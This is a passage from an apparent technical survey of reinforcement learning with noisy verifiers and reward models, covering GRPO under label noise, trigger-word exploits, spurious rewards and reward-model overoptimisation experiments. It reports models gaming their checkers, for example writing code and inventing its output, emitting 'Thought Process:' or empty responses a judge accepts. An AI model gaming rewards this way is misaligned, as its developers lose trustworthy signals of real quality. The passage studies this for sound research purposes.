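Most experiments on noisy checkers use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rad and colleagues analyse it mathematically and predict that constant error rates affect only the speed of learning, as long as Youden's index is positive. At an index of 0.5, training would take about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as with an error-free checker. At zero the policy would drift, and below zero it would get worse.

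They tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs while randomly flipping the checker's results. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training and 20.8% after training with a clean checker. With an index of 0.7 it reached 18.6%, and with an index of 0 it reached 13.4%. When the checker accepted 60% of wrong programs and only 50% of correct ones, accuracy fell to 0.16%. The results match the predicted directions, but training stopped after 1,410 steps, so they do not show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. Two runs with an index of 0.3 also ended differently. The model solved 16.0% of problems when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives.

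Other experiments have found that training can tolerate many random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. By Gupta and Joshi's account, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though the index was still 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

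Noise may not average out as neatly as the formula suggests, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose eight responses to a hard question are all wrong. A perfect checker gives them equal scores, so the policy doesn't change. If a noisy checker accepts one of them by chance, GRPO turns the eight scores into +2.65 for that response and −0.38 for each of the others, so a random mistake produces a large update. Noise that inverts the scores of the whole group only reverses the direction of the update. If this happens 10% of the time, the expected update is still 80% of what it would be without noise.

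Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared two kinds of reward noise on short Python problems, with fresh noise each time a problem came up. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B reached a best validation score of 0.891 when the flips affected whole groups of responses and 0.864 when they affected single responses, against 0.900 without noise. They ran the single-response version only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Flipping the rewards of up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point on average, though the confidence interval at 20% includes a drop of nearly 3 points.

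Some results contradict the claim that noise only slows learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this claim on two small Qwen2.5 models and school-level mathematics problems, increasing computing power by sampling more responses per question. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted even with substantially more computing power. Sampling more responses is not the same as training for more steps, so the study does not settle what happens with longer training, but it does show that extra sampling does not reliably close the gap.

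Many developers add a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy, which can make the loss from noise permanent. Noise shrinks the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers but leaves the penalty unchanged. If the reference policy is right half the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, the best policy is right 88% of the time with a perfect checker, but only 80% of the time when the expected score is 0.1 + 0.7r. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that combined such a penalty with a fixed training budget. Random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

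### Experiments with repeatable errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors in a checker with errors that depend on the response's content. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, where the correct answer is always known, and built mistakes into the checker. Both models scored roughly 20% at the start. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved on one attempt after 500 training steps.

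| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

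Random errors did limited damage, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Repeatable false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, where the checker rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

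Repeatable false positives were much more harmful. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every response passed within about 50 steps. The scores in each group were then equal, so the models had nothing more to learn from. The two trigger words had different effects because the models also changed the rest of their answers when they used them. With "Certainly", they wrote a polite opening followed by mostly correct reasoning, whereas with "python" they wrote code and then made up its output.

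Egashira and colleagues then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers and found that the result depended on how common the phrase was before training and whether responses containing it tended to be right. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses, usually wrong ones. Rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and true reward fell to 0.02. Responses with "let me verify" were about as likely to be wrong as those with "reason step by", but the phrase appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It gradually disappeared during training, and true reward reached 0.89.

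The formula for the expected update helps explain why a rare exploit can disappear. These checkers accepted all correct answers, so a policy that always answered correctly would get the same top score of 1 as one that always used the trigger. The outcome therefore depended on which behaviour grew faster. In the earlier worked example, the checker also rejected some correct answers, so the exploit had a lasting advantage. If the trigger is unreliable, correct answers have the advantage instead. When "python" fooled the checker only half the time, the models did not exploit it, since a wrong answer with the trigger earned 0.5 on average and a correct answer earned 1.

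The overall error rate did not predict the damage well. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse, probably because it rewarded the policy for erring consistently in one direction.

#### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key is also repeatable, since the checker rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticise experiments with random flips for this reason. They re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as 100% wrong and found that at least 16% of its labels were correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 9 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than after training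 on clean data, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

The wrong labels in this dataset were answers that the same model had produced earlier, so the policy could easily produce them again. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy can produce the answer it rewards, and inactive if it can't. An inactive label should do less harm, since no response earns the reward and the question drops out of training. However, this account does not predict a decline as large as the one Zhu and Kang found when they used labels chosen at random, which a policy would seldom match. Accuracy ended 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model.

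Smaller proportions of wrong labels do less damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. In most of seven combinations of model and subject, training with up to 30% wrong labels gave results close to those of clean training. Zhu and Kang's results are broadly compatible, as 10% wrong labels lowered scores by 1.5 points on average. Errors made by people may be more harmful. When Zhu and Kang corrected a set of 600 database questions, 372 of which contained mistakes, models trained on the corrected version were 5 to 12 points more accurate.

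#### Errors in real tests and judges

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest exception to the rule that policies exploit repeatable errors. Zhang trained one copy of a model on a public set of programming tasks with about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass every time, and another copy with about 105 tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the falsely rewarded programs contained real bugs. Yet the two copies differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and the share of false positives did not grow during training.

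One likely reason is that different wrong programs passed each weak test. Learning to pass one faulty test didn't help the policy pass the next, whereas the word "python" worked on every question. Correct programs also passed most of the weak tests, so the policy had little to gain from writing incorrect ones. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and a larger model might find weaknesses that many tests share.

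Language models used as checkers have more general weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the judge tended to approve responses that began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another case, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Plesner and colleagues used language models to predict whether programs would pass their tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it scored only 0.704. They ran each version once, and the two judges differed in the type of errors they made as well as the number.

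### Why random rewards can appear to work

If a coin toss decides every reward, the score contains no information about the response, and the expected update in the formula is zero. Surprisingly, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that such rewards could improve some models at mathematics, though often not Llama3 or OLMo2. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards.

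The paper's explanation is that GRPO departs from the formula by using *clipping*, which limits how far an update can change the probability of a token. Clipping can favour behaviour that is already common in the model, even if the reward is uninformative. This helps if that behaviour happens to be useful.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes much of the gain to test questions that Qwen had seen in its original training data. Gupta and Joshi report that, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that in some experiments random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and even made it worse.

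Memorised questions can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave random rewards to a partly trained OLMo-2 model and replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. According to the paper, random updates can strengthen useful behaviour that the model can already produce. Such gains are weak evidence that a model can learn from a very noisy reward, because most of the ability was there before this training.

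### A reward model freezes the noise in its data

RLHF trains a policy against a reward model, which turns the fresh noise in human judgements into fixed error. Suppose ten people compare two equally good responses and, by chance, seven prefer response A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits these judgements is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If new people compared the responses at every training step, A's lead would average out. But the reward model has learned the 0.85 gap and applies it at every step.

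RLHF is therefore a form of forecast-then-optimise. The reward model is the forecast, and policy training corresponds to the short calculation that finds the newsvendor's best order. The score that a response receives in training is a forecast rather than a true outcome, so the training is not end-to-end, although it may look that way because it adjusts the policy directly for that score.

Two of the sources of error Lambert lists also correspond to the operations researchers'. Approximation error, where the reward model can't represent people's preferences, is misspecification, and estimation error, where the reward model overfits the judgements it learned from, comes from a shortage of data. Lambert's third source, optimisation error, arises because policy training does not find the highest-scoring responses. This can accidentally protect against the reward model's worst mistakes, since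 a policy that searches badly may miss them.

In RLHF, a changing policy can also move away from the responses that people judged. The newsvendor does not have this difficulty, because the shop's order does not affect demand and past records remain relevant whatever it decides.

### Overestimation when a system learns values

The optimiser's curse also appears in reinforcement learning when the rewards themselves are accurate. In *Q-learning*, a system estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s, meaning the total reward that will follow. It can't wait to see all the future rewards, so it updates each estimate towards a target:

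reward received + γ × (highest estimated value among the next actions).

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that taking the highest estimated value makes the target too high. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this happens even if the errors in the estimates average to zero.

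The bias is the same as in Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options, but here it feeds back into later estimates. Suppose every situation offers three worthless actions with errors like those in the example, so that the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The system uses that highest estimate as a target for the previous situation's estimates, so they become too high as well, and so do the targets based on them. The average bias b of an estimate settles where b = γ(b + 0.85). With γ = 0.9, b is 7.65, nine times the original bias.

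Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy, *double Q-learning*, in 2010. The system keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, choosing the action with the highest estimate no longer biases the target upward. An analyst relies on the same principle when scoring a decision on data that weren't used to make it.

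#### Actor-critic methods

A robot arm can move by any amount in many directions, so a system can't list every possible action and pick the best. *Actor-critic* methods instead train a policy, the actor, to choose actions that a learned estimate, the critic, rates highly. The actor might seem safe from the curse because it only takes small steps towards higher estimates and never computes a maximum.

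*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), by Fujimoto and colleagues, shows that overestimation can also arise when a policy is updated in small steps guided by a learned critic. The argument compares two small updates to the same policy, one guided by the critic and the other by the true values. The critic-guided update raises the critic's estimate at least as much as the true-value update does, and the true-value update raises the true value at least as much as the critic-guided one does. So if the critic does not underestimate the policy produced by the true-value update, it can't underestimate the policy produced by the critic-guided update. The reasoning closely resembles Ben-Haim's proof for a choice among options, with a small policy update in place of the choice.

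Fujimoto and colleagues also measured the bias on simulated robots over a million time steps and found clear overestimation in DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates* notes that van Hasselt's approach does not prevent overestimation when actions are continuous. Two critics that learn from much the same experience are likely to share errors, in which case the second is not an independent check on the first.

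Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, *clipped double Q-learning*, uses the lower of two critics' estimates to compute the target. This greatly reduced overestimation, but it can cause underestimation instead. If two unbiased estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower one is too low by 0.56 on average. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) analyses this underestimation.

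If a critic overrates an action, the actor will try it, and the real reward can then correct the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues found overestimation despite this feedback. A policy trained against a frozen reward model gets no such feedback, so it can repeat a wrongly rewarded response indefinitely.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

A separate reward model can turn noisy judgements into fixed errors, but removing it may not solve the problem. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons without a reward model or any sampling of new responses.

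DPO starts from the usual aim of RLHF with a penalty, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a given prompt, the best policy has a known form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

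Any policy can therefore stand for a reward function, the one for which it would be the best policy. DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the term with Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−β[ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))])).

Training then fits the recorded preferences as it would for a reward model, but uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores.

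DPO combines the forecast and the optimisation in one step, but the policy still depends on an estimate from limited data, so errors in the judgements remain. In the example of two equally good responses, seven out of ten people preferred A by chance, which implied a reward gap of 0.85. With β = 0.1, a typical small value, DPO fits these judgements exactly when the term in square brackets is 8.5, which means the policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800. RLHF would have the same best policy if it used the same penalty and a reward model that fitted the ten judgements exactly.

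DPO can also go wrong on responses that nobody compared. The formula depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, relative to the reference policy, so training can satisfy it while making both responses less likely, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the judgements contain no direct evidence of their quality.

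Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimisation occurs in practice. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLIC, which fit the preferences with different loss functions. They found consistent signs of overoptimisation across different limits on the KL divergence, but lacked the resources to test larger models. Lambert also considers these methods prone to overoptimisation, but thinks the trade-off is easier to manage because developers can fix the KL divergence in advance.

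## Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for human judgement

Observing overoptimisation requires tracking both the true reward and the proxy reward as optimisation proceeds. If people supply the true reward, they have to make new judgements at every stage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) collected such judgements for summaries of Reddit posts. It used KL penalties of different strengths to train policies at different distances from the reference policy, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people. The summaries improved with a little optimisation but then got worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

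An experiment like this yields only a few points on a curve, because measuring each point precisely takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues wanted complete curves for reward models of many sizes, so in their 2022 study they replaced the human judges with another reward model. Many later studies have copied this method.

### Replacing people with a reward model

A *gold reward model* is a reward model that stands in for the true reward in an experiment. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained to predict human preferences. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest,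 then optimised the policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. They did not give the policy the gold scores, so they could use those scores to check how much of each rise in proxy reward was real.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

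Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that best-of-n selected using a small proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Samples | Selected response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
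|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranked another response above the correct answer once there were 30 responses to compare. The gold reward then fell and rose again, as it often does for a single prompt. The curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

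### How far best-of-n moves a policy

The horizontal axis of such a curve shows the KL divergence, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses as its measure of optimisation. For example, a policy that keeps drawing responses until it gets one from the top thousandth of the reference policy's output has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

The divergence formula for best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The density for a single response is 1, so the ratio between the two is also nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

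KL = ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. With 1,000 samples, the divergence is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. This is 1 nat less than for the policy that samples only from the top thousandth, because all 1,000 draws fall outside the top thousandth 37% of the time.

Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats, so reaching large divergences takes a lot of computation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* stopped at 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 chips.

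*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although researchers had long treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and keeps rising with n. The error arises because the derivation above assumes that no two draws are the same. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 1,000 samples and responses that each have a probability below one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for long responses but can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

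### Two curves that rise and fall

Gao and colleagues express the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d is roughly proportional to the change itself. After trying several formulas, they settled on these:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

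R(d) is the average gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The researchers estimated the coefficients a and b separately for each method. A higher a means a larger gain from early optimisation, and a higher b means the gain runs out sooner.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain there is a²/(4b). (By the formula, a/(2b) is the distance at which the maximum occurs, though one of the paper's captions gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that point a − b ln d equals b, so the gain is b exp(a/b − 1).

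Past their peaks, both curves eventually fall below zero, where the policy is worse than before optimisation. The best-of-n curve crosses zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at e² (about 7.4) times. The table below illustrates this with invented coefficients that give realistically shaped curves.

| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (a = 1, b = 0.4) |
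|---|---|---|
| Divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Divergence at which the gain is zero again | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples. Increasing n to 60,000 would lower the gain only slightly, to 1.16, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples. With coefficients like these, sampling would become too expensive long before best-of-n reduced the gain much. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because further training steps can keep moving the policy away from the initial policy.

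Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula on data they had not used to choose it. They chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and only then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The gold scores followed the predicted curve. The reinforcement-learning formula, fitted to smaller divergences, also predicted the results at larger ones, but that was not an advance prediction in the same sense.

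Neither formula comes from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't hold for very small changes, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) would fix this, but Gao and colleagues found that this version extrapolated much worse. They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept growing roughly in proportion to d. Their results therefore predict the policy's quality more reliably than they predict the optimistic bias.

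### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could treat a as constant and let only b vary with size. Developers could in principle use these trends to estimate the best achievable gold score for a reward model of a new size.

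Small changes in b can have large effects. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the reinforcement-learning peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise the gain at that peak from 1.79 to 3.09.

More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a test loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686. Four passes reduced it to 0.684, whereas a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

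Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* offers a counterexample. Among five reward models trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical, the one with the highest test loss showed no overoptimisation under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Test loss may separate a good reward model from a poor one, but it doesn't reliably rank reward models of similar quality.

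Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. One might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors faster, and much larger policies may still do so, since the study compared only two sizes.

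### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but its gold score there was no better than that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance, so stopping training early would have given the same result.

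The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold reward, which increased the optimistic bias. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

They caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They trained with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which already discourages large steps away from the most recent version of the policy and so indirectly slows its drift from the initial one. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

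If a penalty only works like early stopping, it can keep a policy from going past the peak but can't raise the peak. It can also stop the policy too soon. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a penalty strong enough to eliminate overoptimisation on its own significantly reduced final performance.

### Why KL divergence does not compare methods

As KL divergence increased, the score from the stand-in for human judgement rose and then fell more slowly under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. But the two methods increase divergence at very different rates, so this does not make reinforcement learning safer. Best-of-n only chooses among responses that the initial policy already produces, and its divergence grows with ln n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the last step produced, and without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly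 with the square of the number of steps.

Some of that movement has nothing to do with reward. Suppose the reference policy begins 1% of its responses with "Sure", and training makes it begin all of them that way, with no other change. The divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the same as for best-of-n with 270 samples, yet the responses are no better or worse. A harmful change can also produce very little divergence. Suppose a policy learns to always give a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, and the reference policy would have given that answer one time in a million on those prompts. Averaged over all prompts, the divergence is only about 0.014 nats.

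The divergence is still a useful scale for one method and one set-up, as the regular curves show. Gao and colleagues found the proxy reward more informative for comparing methods, since both methods work by raising it. The gold scores of reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy reward to match the gold score of best-of-n, but its gold score went on to reach a higher peak.

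### The same pattern with other models

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's private models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reproduced their main results with open ones, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The fall in gold reward was clear with PPO. With best-of-n, the researchers had trouble seeing it until they reversed 25% of the labels, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Gao and colleagues had seen the fall without label noise, but they drew nearly five times as many samples.

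*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the same pattern when the proxy reward is a score against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The researchers trained a policy on medical questions and measured its gold score on a separate benchmark. Both scores rose for about 240 training steps. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2% to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell by 22 percentage points from its peak. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses gold models to study repeated relabelling.

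### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gain depends on the number of human comparisons, which are often the most expensive input. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula for this relationship in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The reference policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt to compare. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Best-of-n was then applied to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples each, which corresponds to a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 8 nats. Each proxy's peak gain was the highest average gold reward it reached at any number of samples.

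The peak gain rose almost linearly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks (R² = 0.992), compared with 80.3% for a line in √M (R² = 0.803) and 57.1% for a line in M (R² = 0.571).

The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

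#### The theoretical limit

Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simplified model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Any given prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The policy can draw on M comparisons and may move at most K nats from the reference policy. Its average gain then can't exceed

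s √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where min stands for the smaller of the two quantities in brackets. The proof sets one limit based on K and another based on M, and the policy has to respect both.

The reference policy chooses without any information about rewards, so its reward is a draw from the normal distribution. The limit based on K then follows from a standard inequality that restricts how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. Here it implies that the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). Best-of-n with error-free scores comes close to this limit. With 1,000 samples it gains 3.24s, the expected maximum of 1,000 normal draws, while the limit at 5.9 nats is 3.44s.

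The limit based on M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average no more than 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. It therefore can't do better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about s√(2 ln(2pM)).

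If p is 0.01, for instance, the limit based on M is 2.27s for 600 comparisons and 4.17s for 300,000. In the second case, the two limits are equal at 8.7 nats, and letting the policy move further can't raise the maximum gain.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons and proxy can come within a constant factor of the limit. Their construction takes a group of about √(2M) responses and compares every pair in it. In the experiments, each response appeared in only one comparison, so the results support the shape of the formula but do not test the construction.

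#### How firmly the data support the formula

The researchers repeated the analysis for ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method. As an alternative to best-of-n, they reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. R² for √(ln M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992.

However, ln M often fits about as well. With clean labels, the smallest proxy had an R² of 0.992 for √(ln M) and 0.990 for ln M under best-of-n, a difference that was not statistically significant. The noisy runs drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, so 33.6% of labels differed from the clean ones. In those runs, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy (0.954 against 0.951 under best-of-n) and slightly worse for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. √(ln M) fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies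 with clean labels.

This is unsurprising, because the two formulas are hard to tell apart over the range tested. If the curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the gap between them at any point in that range is at most about 4% of the total rise. They diverge at larger amounts of data, where another gain of the same size would require a total of 150 million comparisons under ln M and 1.2 billion under the other formula. The experiments therefore show that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but not exactly how fast.

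Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 in the smallest version to 1,000 in the largest, so the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts grew together. Some of the gain may come from the greater variety, and more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the gold scores were also skewed towards low values rather than normally distributed, as the theory assumes.

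#### A limit on the gain, not an explanation of the fall

The proxy in the theoretical construction, unlike an ordinary reward model, gives each response its *posterior mean*, the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Like Smith and Winkler's remedy, this removes the optimistic bias, so the average proxy reward of any policy that relies on the comparisons equals its average true reward.

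With such a proxy, optimising harder can't lower the true reward on average, though the reward may level off as K increases. This is because a policy allowed to move 10 nats can still make any choice available at 5 nats, and the proxy is right on average about which choice is better. The theory bounds how much a policy can gain from its data but doesn't explain why gold scores drop in experiments. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to set K in proportion to ln(pM) and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation. Their theorem shows that a larger budget brings little benefit, but the evidence that it does harm comes from experiments with imperfect reward models.

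### A gold model is not a person

In all these experiments, the gold model's errors count as truth. For the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the pothole answer (0.55) above the sponge (0.48), and few people would agree. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the method also misses any gap between recorded preferences and what people really want. A policy can therefore exploit that gap without the gold score showing it.

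Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be correlated. Their gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family. If related models share a weakness, such as scoring long answers too highly, a policy that exploits it will raise both the gold and proxy scores, and the experiment will understate overoptimisation.

A stand-in that agrees well with people can still give misleading results about overoptimisation. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared preferences from people, from a varied pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of their labels reversed, and from a single GPT-4 annotator. Policies trained on the first two improved and then got worse as optimisation continued. Policies trained on GPT-4's preferences did not get worse, even though GPT-4 agreed with people more often than the noisy pool did. GPT-4's judgements were much more consistent than people's, and the paper suggests that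 inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, with more errors to exploit. An experimenter who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that developers could safely optimise for much longer than they can.

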